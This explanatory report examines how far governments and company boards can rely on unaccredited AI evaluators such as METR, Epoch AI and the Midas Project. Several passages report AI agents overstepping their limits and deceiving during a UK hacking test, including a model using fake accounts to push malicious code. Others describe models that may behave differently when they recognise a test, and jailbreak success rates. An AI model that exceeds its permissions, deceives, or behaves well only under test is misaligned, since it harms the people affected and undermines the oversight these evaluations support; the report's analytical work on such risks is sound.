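METR revised the measure several times in 2026. In January, METR (2026) added tasks and changed or removed others that had confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes a model could exploit. It recalculated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models, and most of the new figures fell within the old intervals. In March it corrected a mistake in its calculation, an extra term that made every curve too flat, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The latest version, from November, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks.

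METR (2026) then tested how much the results depended on its other choices. In one test, it counted Opus 4.6 as passing every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record but cut its time horizon from 12 hours to nine, because failures on easy tasks flatten the curve relating success to task length, which raises the predicted success rate on long tasks. In another test, METR left out the tasks whose solutions are public, and the horizon fell to just over seven hours. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks. METR suspects that the drop mostly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result.

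METR publishes its code and data, so outsiders can check its calculations. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A rise in METR's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. Some of their estimates for older models fall outside METR's confidence intervals, but Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the overall growth.

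*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people never changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The horizons of individual models were much less secure, because a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A minister can therefore rely on METR's trend more than on its figure for any one model, although ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which might also change the doubling time.

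### How the trend compared with later models

In March 2025 METR estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that the pace might have increased in 2024. The best model then had a horizon of about one hour. Doubling every seven months would have produced a horizon of about 3.3 hours a year later (2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3), and doubling every four months, eight hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and even the bottom of its interval is above 3.3 hours, so the long-run trend underestimated growth.

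Early in 2026 the forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Growth had not slowed by November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year, and that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

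METR's staff have found the pace hard to predict. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought this was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. The November figure, a working week, lies between the two forecasts, though METR had changed its tasks by then.

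The growth is well supported for the kind of task METR uses, which is self-contained with a clear measure of success. Its relevance to ordinary work is more disputed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares projections based on METR's measure with data OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their companies. At 80% reliability, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam made the projections by converting another index of AI ability into METR's units, so the comparison is stronger evidence against extrapolating from METR's chart than against METR's measurements. Employees may also give models vague or impossible tasks, which METR tries to exclude.

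METR has started to measure less tidy work. Its latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. The staff rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

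### A result that METR later revisited

In July 2025 METR published a randomised trial of 16 experienced programmers working on software projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Critics objected that the group was small and that many of the programmers were new to the main AI tool. METR itself had warned readers not to generalise from the result.

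METR then ran a larger trial and reported in February 2026 that programmers returning from the first trial were now about 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. It described this as weak evidence. Some programmers had refused to take part, or had held back certain tasks, because they did not want to work without AI, so the trial probably missed the cases where AI helped most. METR said it would redesign the experiment.

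The first result may have been right for the tools of early 2025. But a company still quoting it a year later to show that AI slows programmers down would have been relying on a finding that its source no longer considered current.

### The UK institute's results

In May 2024 the UK AI Security Institute reported that basic jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, worked on all five of the leading models it had tested. It did not name the models, so nobody could repeat the exact tests, but anyone could test the general claim on models already on sale. That spring, three researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, had broken the safeguards of models from several leading companies with simple attacks. Their work was separate from the institute's, so it is good confirmation of the general claim.

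The institute has also reported improvement, which makes its warnings easier to believe. In December 2025 it compared two models released six months apart and found that the newer one took its experts about 40 times as long to jailbreak with a method that worked across many dangerous biological questions. They still found such a jailbreak in every system they tested.

In August 2026 the institute had to report on a failure of its own, the hacking test in which Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people. It had given AI agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions by agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reports that some of the agents showed signs of deception.

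Anthropic's own assessment of the same events also found that Claude Mythos 5 had been the most aggressive model, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The agreement between the two organisations is strong evidence, because Anthropic had a commercial reason to dispute the finding.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests for about eight weeks. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a review of test design. Private companies made similar mistakes that summer, so AISI's official status did not protect it from a common error. The pause also affected the evidence available to ministers. If AISI published no warning about a model's hacking ability during those weeks, the reason may be that it wasn't running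 the tests.

### CAISI and DeepSeek

CAISI published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to dig.watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek lagged behind the American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models did.

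The government presented these results as a national victory, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that he also called reliance on DeepSeek's models "dangerous and shortsighted". Winsome Marketing, a marketing agency with no special standing in AI testing, objected that President Trump's AI plan had ordered CAISI to look for foreign influence in Chinese models, and that CAISI had not published the test cases behind at least one finding. The order does not make the results wrong, but it helps to explain why CAISI looked for Chinese propaganda rather than any other kind.

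Earlier work by others supports the security finding but weakens the inference that American models have strong safeguards. In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania gave 50 harmful prompts to several models. DeepSeek's R1 let through all of them. OpenAI's o1-preview let through 26%, but Llama 3.1, from the American company Meta, let through 96%.

The performance finding has also held up, with some qualifications. METR had used its own tasks to test DeepSeek's models from mid-2025 and had found them about as capable of working alone as the leading models of late 2024. In a later evaluation, NIST found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI's scores for DeepSeek V4, which NIST describes as the most capable Chinese model up to that point, show a more uneven gap:

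| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software (PortBench, CAISI's own test) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Hacking (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek nearly matched the American models on the public mathematics and science tests but trailed far behind GPT-5.5 on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. Answers to public tests can end up in training data, so the private test may be fairer, but it may also happen to suit American models. Outsiders can rerun the public tests but must trust CAISI on PortBench, where the result matters more to the argument.

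### Measuring data centres from outside

Epoch AI tested OpenAI's o3 model and got a much lower score than the company's headline figure. It also monitors AI data centres, and since November 2025 it has published a database of the largest ones, based on satellite images, building permits and company announcements.

An evaluator can estimate a site's power use from its cooling equipment, because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat that must be removed. Suppose an image shows 200 cooling units and each can remove two megawatts of heat (these figures are invented). The site can then run about 400 megawatts of equipment. If each chip and its supporting equipment use two kilowatts, that is enough for about 200,000 chips. The count of cooling units is reliable, but the conversion to chips could be wrong by a large margin. For example, if each unit removes only 1.5 megawatts, the estimate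 falls to 150,000 chips.

One of these estimates publicly contradicted a company. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that xAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis was the first training cluster to reach one gigawatt. Epoch AI replied that satellite images showed only enough cooling for about 350 megawatts, and that it expected the site to reach a gigawatt in May. Epoch's conversion from cooling to power would have to be off by a factor of nearly three to explain the difference. Musk may have been counting power available to the site rather than power the chips could use, in which case both figures could be correct.

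A fair test of Epoch AI's accuracy would compare all its estimates with metered power use that companies disclosed later. Companies seldom disclose this for a single site, and an executive's announcement is a poor substitute. For now, readers can check how Epoch AI reached its estimates, but companies have disclosed too little metered data to score their accuracy.

### Tracking changes to published policies

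The Midas Project, a nonprofit that presses AI companies to keep their promises, runs Watchtower, a tracker that records changes to the companies' published policies. In March 2025 the group noticed that Anthropic had removed from its website several voluntary commitments made with the Biden administration in 2023. Anyone could confirm this by comparing saved copies of the page.

Some readers inferred that Anthropic had abandoned the commitments. Anthropic replied that it still stood by them and would add a section to its website to make this clear. The tracker was right about the text, but the readers' inference remained in dispute.

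In February 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own safety framework required. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only if such a model could also work alone for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The allegation depended on how to interpret that wording, and a court or regulator would be better placed to decide that than a tracker.

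A tracker of this kind will rarely be wrong about whether a sentence has changed. False alarms come from treating a routine edit as a retreat. A board should ask to see both versions of the text and ask the company what its staff now do differently.

### What outsiders cannot see

A company cannot easily hide a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, because its land, power supply, permits and cooling equipment all leave public traces. It also cannot reliably withdraw a published policy, because other people may have saved it.

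Training leaves no such trace, because a building looks the same from above whether its chips are training a new model, running a small experiment or answering customers' questions. Photographs also can't show what training data a company chose, or whether it decided to reward a model for finishing a task without checking how it did so. If only employees use a model, no outside customers can notice its faults. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to have private access to training processes, staff interviews and records of how a company divides its computing power.

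Monitors sometimes learn about such things from leaks, lawsuits or job advertisements, which appear unpredictably and usually only when someone has a reason to disclose the information.

### Models that recognise a test

All three groups face the problem that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed AI models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people. A model that recognises a test will not necessarily change its behaviour.

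The UK institute's incident shows that test results can be hard to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that the institute and Anthropic disagreed about why. Training may have improved the newer models, or they may have detected that they were being tested. A minister would want to know which explanation is right before approving one of these models.

The effect on the bank's estimate can be large. The nonprofit in the earlier example warned about 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Suppose half of the dangerous models it would have caught recognise the test and behave well, so it catches only 40%. A clean result would then lower the estimated danger from 5% to 3.4% rather than 1.2%. A warning would raise it to 17% rather than 30%, because false alarms would make up more of the warnings.

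Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test by using real documents, realistic delays and ordinary mistakes. The bank has an advantage because it can build a trial from its own accounts and messages. It could also compare the model's behaviour in the trial with its behaviour in a sample of real work under human supervision.

### Effort and ability

Test results also depend on how hard the tester works to draw out what a model can do. This work, called elicitation, includes finding good instructions, connecting the model to suitable tools and giving it enough computing power. METR tries out each new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses the software that will run it, and fixes failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability. It also looks for runs where the model cheated or ran out of computing budget. This usually takes at least one or two weeks.

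Computing power alone can change an evaluation's result. In March 2026 researchers at the UK institute reported that models did up to 59% better at simulated attacks on computer networks when they could use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million. The researchers did not see the improvement level off. A test limited to 10 million tokens would have understated what a determined attacker could achieve.

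The number of attempts matters for the same reason. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 50 attempts on average. A tester who tries 20 times has a 67% chance of seeing no success (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). After 200 attempts, the chance is below 2%. A report that a model "could not" do something is therefore weak evidence if the tester made little effort, but a genuine success shows that the model has the ability regardless of effort.

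This gives well-funded testers an advantage, especially the developer, which can use as much computing power as it likes and knows its model best. But a developer that wants a low danger rating has less reason to try hard. A board should ask any source that reports a reassuring result how many attempts it made, how much it spent on each, and whether more effort was still improving the score when testing stopped.

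### Why the record cannot rank the groups

None of the three groups has enough resolved claims for a fair ranking. Suppose evaluators had been right in four of five checked cases and monitors in two of five (both figures are invented). The 95% confidence intervals for their true accuracy would run from about 28% to 99% for evaluators and from about 5% to 85% for monitors, so the monitors could easily be the more accurate group.

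The groups also answer questions of different difficulty, which distorts any comparison of their records. The Midas Project can compare two web pages to see whether a sentence disappeared. No one can look up a model's true time horizon, so a reanalysis can show that METR's figure is fragile but not what the right figure is.

The groups also overlap. Epoch AI tests models and monitors data centres. In January 2026 METR moved its evaluations to Inspect, a software framework that the UK institute developed and many other evaluators use. A fault in Inspect could mislead an official source and an unaccredited evaluator in the same way.

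## When should a government or board act on an unaccredited warning?

Nobody can yet rank AI assessors by accuracy, so a board that waits for a proven source may wait for years. It can decide sooner by comparing what it would lose by acting on a false warning with what it would lose by ignoring a true one.

### The action threshold

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L if the danger is real. The board pays C either way. If p is the probability of danger, the precaution saves p × L on average, so it is worth taking when p × L is greater than C. In other words, the board should act when:

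p > C ÷ L

After weighing the nonprofit's warning against the developer's reassurance, the bank's directors put the chance that the model was dangerous at 23%. Suppose a dangerous model would cost the bank about £100 million. A short delay costing £2 million is worthwhile if the chance is above 2%, so the directors should delay. Withdrawing the model would cost £40 million, mostly in lost savings, and is not worthwhile if the chance is below 40%.

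Directors who disagree about the probability may still agree about what to do. If one puts it at 5% and another at 35%, both should support the delay and oppose withdrawal. They need to resolve the disagreement only when their estimates fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

The formula assumes that the precaution always works. A delay prevents harm only if the bank uses it to find and repair the fault. If the bank would succeed only half the time, the threshold for a delay doubles to 4%.

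The formula also treats a loss of 100 as 50 times as bad as a loss of 2. A loss that would bankrupt the bank is worse than that, which lowers the threshold. If customers bore half of a loss of 100 and the board counted only its own half, it would not withdraw the model until the probability of the loss passed 80% (40 ÷ 50). A minister should count everyone's losses, including those of people who would have benefited from the model.

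### What a second test is worth

The board could also pay a second evaluator to test the model before deciding whether to withdraw it. Suppose this evaluator has the same error rates as the nonprofit, and their errors are independent. A second warning would raise the estimate from 23% to about 71%, and a clean result would lower it to about 6%. The board would withdraw the model after a warning and use it after a clean result.

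Without the test, the board would use the model and expect to lose 23 units. With it, there is a 26% chance of a warning, after which the board would pay 40 to withdraw the model. There is a 74% chance of a clean result, after which it would expect to lose about 6.2. The average cost is:

0.26 × 40 + 0.74 × 6.2 ≈ 15

The test saves about 8 units, so the bank should pay no more than that for it. If waiting for the result costs 2, the evaluator's fee should be no more than 6. A test has this kind of value only when its result could change the decision. If withdrawal cost 75 instead of 40, even a second warning would not justify withdrawing, so the board would gain nothing by paying for the test.

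Shared errors quickly reduce the value of a second test. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the second test has the same weakness as the first and reproduces its result, right or wrong. A second warning would then raise the estimate only to about 44%, and the test would be worth less than 2 units. If the chance were one in two, a second warning would leave the estimate at about 33%. The board would use the model whatever the result, so the test would be worthless for this decision.

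The bank's own trial with 600 locked dummy transfers would be worth more, about 13 units before subtracting its costs, because it would produce far fewer wrong results.

### A graded response

Most boards have options between using a model freely and withdrawing it. Suppose the bank could require staff to approve every large transfer, which would cost 10 and prevent half of the loss. This restriction is worthwhile if the probability of danger is above 20% (10 ÷ 50). It also makes withdrawal harder to justify, because withdrawal would cost 30 more than the restriction and prevent only the remaining 50. The board should withdraw the model only if the probability of danger is above 60% (30 ÷ 50).

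| Estimated danger | Expected cost of using the model | Expected cost of restricting it | Cost of withdrawing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 6 | 13 | 40 |
| 23% | 23 | 21.5 | 40 |
| 71% | 71 | 45.5 | 40 |

In the 1970s, American regulators restricted nitrites, which preserve bacon and ham, after scientists found that they can form cancer-causing substances in the body. Nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning, and no single substitute did everything they did. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner describe how the Department of Agriculture required producers to use less nitrite and to add a form of vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the harmful reaction. Over about 20 years, the nitrite left in cured meat fell to a fifth of its earlier level, with no loss of protection against botulism.

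A bank could respond to warnings in five steps. The percentages come from the invented example, and the deadlines are only suggestions.

| Step | Evidence needed | Who must answer, and by when |
|---|---|---|
| Request data | A specific claim that someone could check, from any source | The developer, within five working days |
| Commission a replication | The developer's reply leaves the claim open, and a result could change the decision | An evaluator the bank has chosen, within four weeks |
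| Delay | An estimate above 2%, and work under way that could settle the claim | The risk committee, which must end or renew the delay within 30 days |
| Restrict | An estimate above 20%, and a restriction that would prevent this particular harm | The head of payments, within one day, with a monthly review |
| Withdraw | An estimate above 60%, or above 40% if no restriction would work | The full board, within a week, after hearing the developer |

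The bank can take the steps out of order. If losses could begin tonight, the head of payments should restrict the model first and ask for data in the morning.

The bank should send its question to a named person, because a question to "the company" can pass between departments for weeks. The EU's code of practice for the most capable models makes it easier to identify that person. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), providers must define, and describe in their safety frameworks, who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that it is adequate. The owner of the relevant risk is the obvious person to answer the bank.

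If the reply does not address the claim itself, the bank should treat it like a missed deadline and go on to the next step.

### Warnings of catastrophe

The threshold formula gives strange results when the possible loss is enormous. If the loss from a catastrophe would be a million times the cost of a precaution, the threshold is a probability of one in a million. Few ministers could be confident that the chance of a stranger's warning being true was lower than that. A government that applied the formula literally might spend its whole budget on whichever dangers people described in the most extreme terms.

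Ignoring every unlikely danger would be just as unreasonable, because governments rightly prepare for floods and pandemics that are improbable in any given year. One compromise is to require a minimum standard of evidence, such as a failure that a second team has reproduced, before taking expensive measures. The government can still take cheap steps without such evidence. It should also ask whether a precaution could itself contribute to a catastrophe. For example, withdrawing a model that helps hospitals resist cyberattacks could leave them more vulnerable.

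A minimum standard might exclude a true warning about something that has never happened. Preparation can reduce this problem by making later action faster and cheaper. The bank could insist on a contract that lets it switch the model off within an hour, and keep enough trained staff to process payments without it.

### How common are false alarms?

A board that follows these thresholds will often act on false warnings. Of the nonprofit's 135 warnings about 1,000 models, 95 would be false. Delaying all 135 models would cause 270 units of loss and could prevent up to 4,000 units of loss from the 40 dangerous ones. Withdrawing all 135 would cause 5,400 units of loss, more than it could prevent. Short delays can therefore be sensible even if most of them prove unnecessary.

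Critics of precaution argue that governments overreact to warnings, at great cost. Hansen and Tickner investigated this claim for the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm and compared each with scientific reviews, preferring those by international bodies.

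A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose that risk.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
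| Critics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

Hansen and Tickner found four false alarms among 88 cases and concluded that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. But most of the other cases are unresolved or raise a different question, so four out of 88 is not a false alarm rate. Of the 32 resolved cases, 28 were real risks and four were false alarms, a rate of one in eight. Another 32 cases are disputed, and if all of them turned out to be harmless, the rate would be 36 out of 64, or 56%.

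The review took most of its cases from a few books and articles that criticised overreaction, which should have made false alarms look common. But its definition of a false alarm makes them look rarer. It excludes the MMR scare because regulators kept recommending the vaccine, even though many British parents stopped giving it to their children. The review therefore tests how often regulators act unnecessarily, and is weak evidence about how often outsiders' warnings are false.

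Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that the criteria in an earlier article on the same 88 cases could label a risk "real" when nobody had demonstrated harm, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. Some verdicts in the 2013 version are still open to question. It lists the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate as a real risk, while the US Food and Drug Administration classes it as generally safe. Hansen and Tickner concede that the sorting was partly subjective and that other researchers might reach somewhat different numbers.

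The swine flu case shows that a false alarm can come from an official source. In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a virus resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. On the advice of federal health officials, President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The pandemic never came, and after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, officials suspended the programme because of a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease.

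Ford's decision may still have been reasonable. The 1957 flu pandemic had cost the United States about $7 billion, and the 1968 pandemic about $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have prevented losses on that scale, spending $135 million on it was worthwhile when the chance of a pandemic exceeded about 2% to 3.5%. This calculation leaves out the vaccine's side effects, which would raise the threshold.

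The government could also have made the vaccine and stored it until there was clearer evidence of a pandemic, as one adviser suggested. The director of the Center for Disease Control feared that people would die while the vaccine was being distributed, and the advisory committee never properly discussed the idea. Two small studies then suggested that the virus was fairly mild, but the programme went ahead. An automatic review before the first injections would have given officials a reason to consider this evidence openly.

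Governments have also ignored true warnings. The European Environment Agency recounts that a disease around Minamata Bay in Japan was traced in 1956 to waste from a chemical factory, but the government did not stop the pollution or ban people from eating the fish. In 1994, French beekeepers began reporting that bees were not returning to their hives. Evidence pointed to an insecticide that farmers used to coat seeds, and France eventually banned it for sunflowers and maize. The beekeepers noticed the problem early because they saw the hives every day. But the agency mostly chose cases in which harm followed a warning, so its examples do not show how often ignoring a warning is a mistake.

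### What Delaware law expects of directors

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts strongly influence how directors respond to warnings. Section 141(e) of the state's corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert's report, if they reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence and if the expert was chosen for the company with reasonable care. The section does not require accreditation, so a board that has checked an evaluator's record and methods could rely on its report. This protection fits a second evaluator hired by the bank better than it fits the nonprofit or the developer, since the bank selected neither of them as its adviser.

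Directors can also be liable for failing to oversee a company's risks. BCLP's *Recent Delaware Cases Clarify Caremark Oversight Duties for Directors and Executive Officers* describes two kinds of claim, named after the 1996 *Caremark* decision. Shareholders can argue that the directors "utterly failed" to set up a system for reporting risks, or that they had one but consciously ignored its red flags.

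*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is an example of the first kind. Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and some customers died. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because the complaint suggested that the board had no system for monitoring food safety, a "mission critical" matter for a food company. Claims that a board failed in its oversight are still very hard to win. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes a description of them as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law".

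Courts have also inferred poor oversight when complaints about a mission-critical area had no way to reach the board, according to the National Law Review. A bank whose AI model moves customers' money should make sure a warning sent to its general inbox reaches the risk committee. A 2023 opinion published on Justia confirms that officers owe a duty of oversight too, so the head of payments cannot leave oversight entirely to the directors.

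In August 2026, a Delaware court dismissed claims that Boeing's directors had ignored warnings before a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, came off an aircraft in flight in January 2024. According to Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, the board had received detailed accounts of safety problems and of what managers were doing about them. The court regarded the alleged warnings as "yellow flags" at most, and agreed with Boeing that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". The three lawyers work for the firm that represents Boeing, so they may emphasise the parts of the ruling that favour directors.

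These cases suggest that directors do not have to agree with a warning, but that they are much safer if the board's records show they received it, had it investigated and gave reasons for their decision. A specific warning that the model conceals failed transfers deserves particular care, because concealment could put the bank in breach of the law. But shareholders have to show bad faith, not just a mistake, so a board could meet its legal duties and still make a decision that a better analysis would have prevented.

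### How a warning becomes official in the European Union

The EU has a procedure that can turn evidence from outsiders into an official warning. The AI Act's scientific panel of 60 experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's criteria for systemic risk. A simple majority of the panel must approve the alert, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

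An alert must give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons, and under *Article 90* it may include information the panel gathered on its own initiative. An unaccredited evaluator could therefore send its findings to the panel, whose members would judge them on their merits.

After an alert, the Commission can demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model itself and request corrective measures. It has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026 (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). If a third of its members agree, the panel can also take the smaller step of asking the Commission to request information from a developer, though the AI Office may refuse. "Reason to suspect" is a low standard, but it is appropriate because the procedure begins with questions.

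Some panel members have close links with unaccredited evaluators. They include Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, and Miles Brundage, who was lead author on *Frontier AI Auditing*. Their experience should help the panel recognise a good test, but a member might have to vote on a warning from their own organisation. Members publish declarations of interest, and the AI Office is responsible for managing conflicts.

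Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts for the year starting in August 2025, before it gained its full powers. But it did not appoint the panel until June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for the first ten of those 12 months.

On 9 October 2026, the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The European Commission's page about the panel, updated on 5 November, mentions the meeting but no alert. Later that month, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

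### Should decision-makers wait for officials?

A minister could decide to act only on warnings from official sources, because voters can remove a government that makes bad decisions but cannot dismiss the staff of a nonprofit evaluator. If ministers routinely did what the nonprofit recommended, it would have power over companies and citizens without being accountable to them.

This is a good reason not to let an outside group make the decision, but a minister can use the group's evidence and still answer to parliament for the result. If the evidence is so technical that nobody in the ministry can follow the group's reasoning, the minister may in effect be approving a decision the group has already made. The ministry should have its own experts check the evidence, and publish its reasons so that others can challenge them.

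Official procedures also protect companies. A regulator normally has to tell a company what it is accused of, hear its reply and allow an appeal. A developer that loses customers because of a false report by a private group may have no remedy except an expensive lawsuit.

How much protection a developer deserves depends on what the decision-maker is doing. A bank can decline to buy a model for almost any commercial reason. A minister who bans a model for everyone is using state power, and should hear from the developer first, or soon afterwards in an emergency. A minister deciding whether to use the model in a benefits agency is somewhere in between, because public bodies must treat suppliers fairly but can still require them to pass a test.

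Officials can also apply the same test to every company, whereas outsiders choose whom to investigate. A minister can partly correct for this selection by asking every company that sells a similar model the same questions.

Lobbyists are another concern, because a rival company or campaign group could pay for an alarming report. If every warning led to a ban, people would have a strong incentive to produce more. But companies lobby officials as well. Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents indicating that some companies recruited respected scientists, journalists and politicians to cast doubt on hazards linked to their products. A graded response limits what a misleading warning can achieve, because the first step is only a request for data.

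The MMR scare is a strong argument for trusting officials. It began in 1998 with a study of only 12 children. Health agencies went on recommending the vaccine, and large studies later found no link with autism. The threshold formula supports the agencies' decision, because withdrawing the vaccine over a false warning could have done great harm by causing measles outbreaks. It also supports running the large studies, which carried far less risk than withdrawal and could show whether the warning was true.

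One reason not to wait for an official answer is that the bank could lose money in the meantime. Suppose a dangerous model would cost the bank 5 units a month, and an official answer would take six months. If there is a 23% chance that the model is dangerous, using it during that time would cost about 7 units on average (0.23 × 5 × 6 = 6.9), more than three times the cost of the short delay.

Officials may also lack the staff or information to answer. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism of the pace and resourcing of the AI Act's enforcement. The newsletter's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for stricter AI rules. Martino Lena points out that companies' own criteria still partly determine what counts as safe. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, but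 that companies may not have to report future incidents.

Official recognition of assessors may not solve the problem either. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

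Defenders of official bodies could reply that these are reasons to give those bodies more money and stronger powers. If ministers get used to free warnings from nonprofits, they may never pay for a public institute that can do the work properly. This is a real danger, but a minister can reduce it by using outside warnings to start an official investigation. For example, the minister could restrict a model for 30 days while the government's institute examines the claim. The restriction would end unless the minister published reasons for renewing it. The 30 days should begin only when the institute has the access it needs, or the developer could defeat the investigation by stalling.
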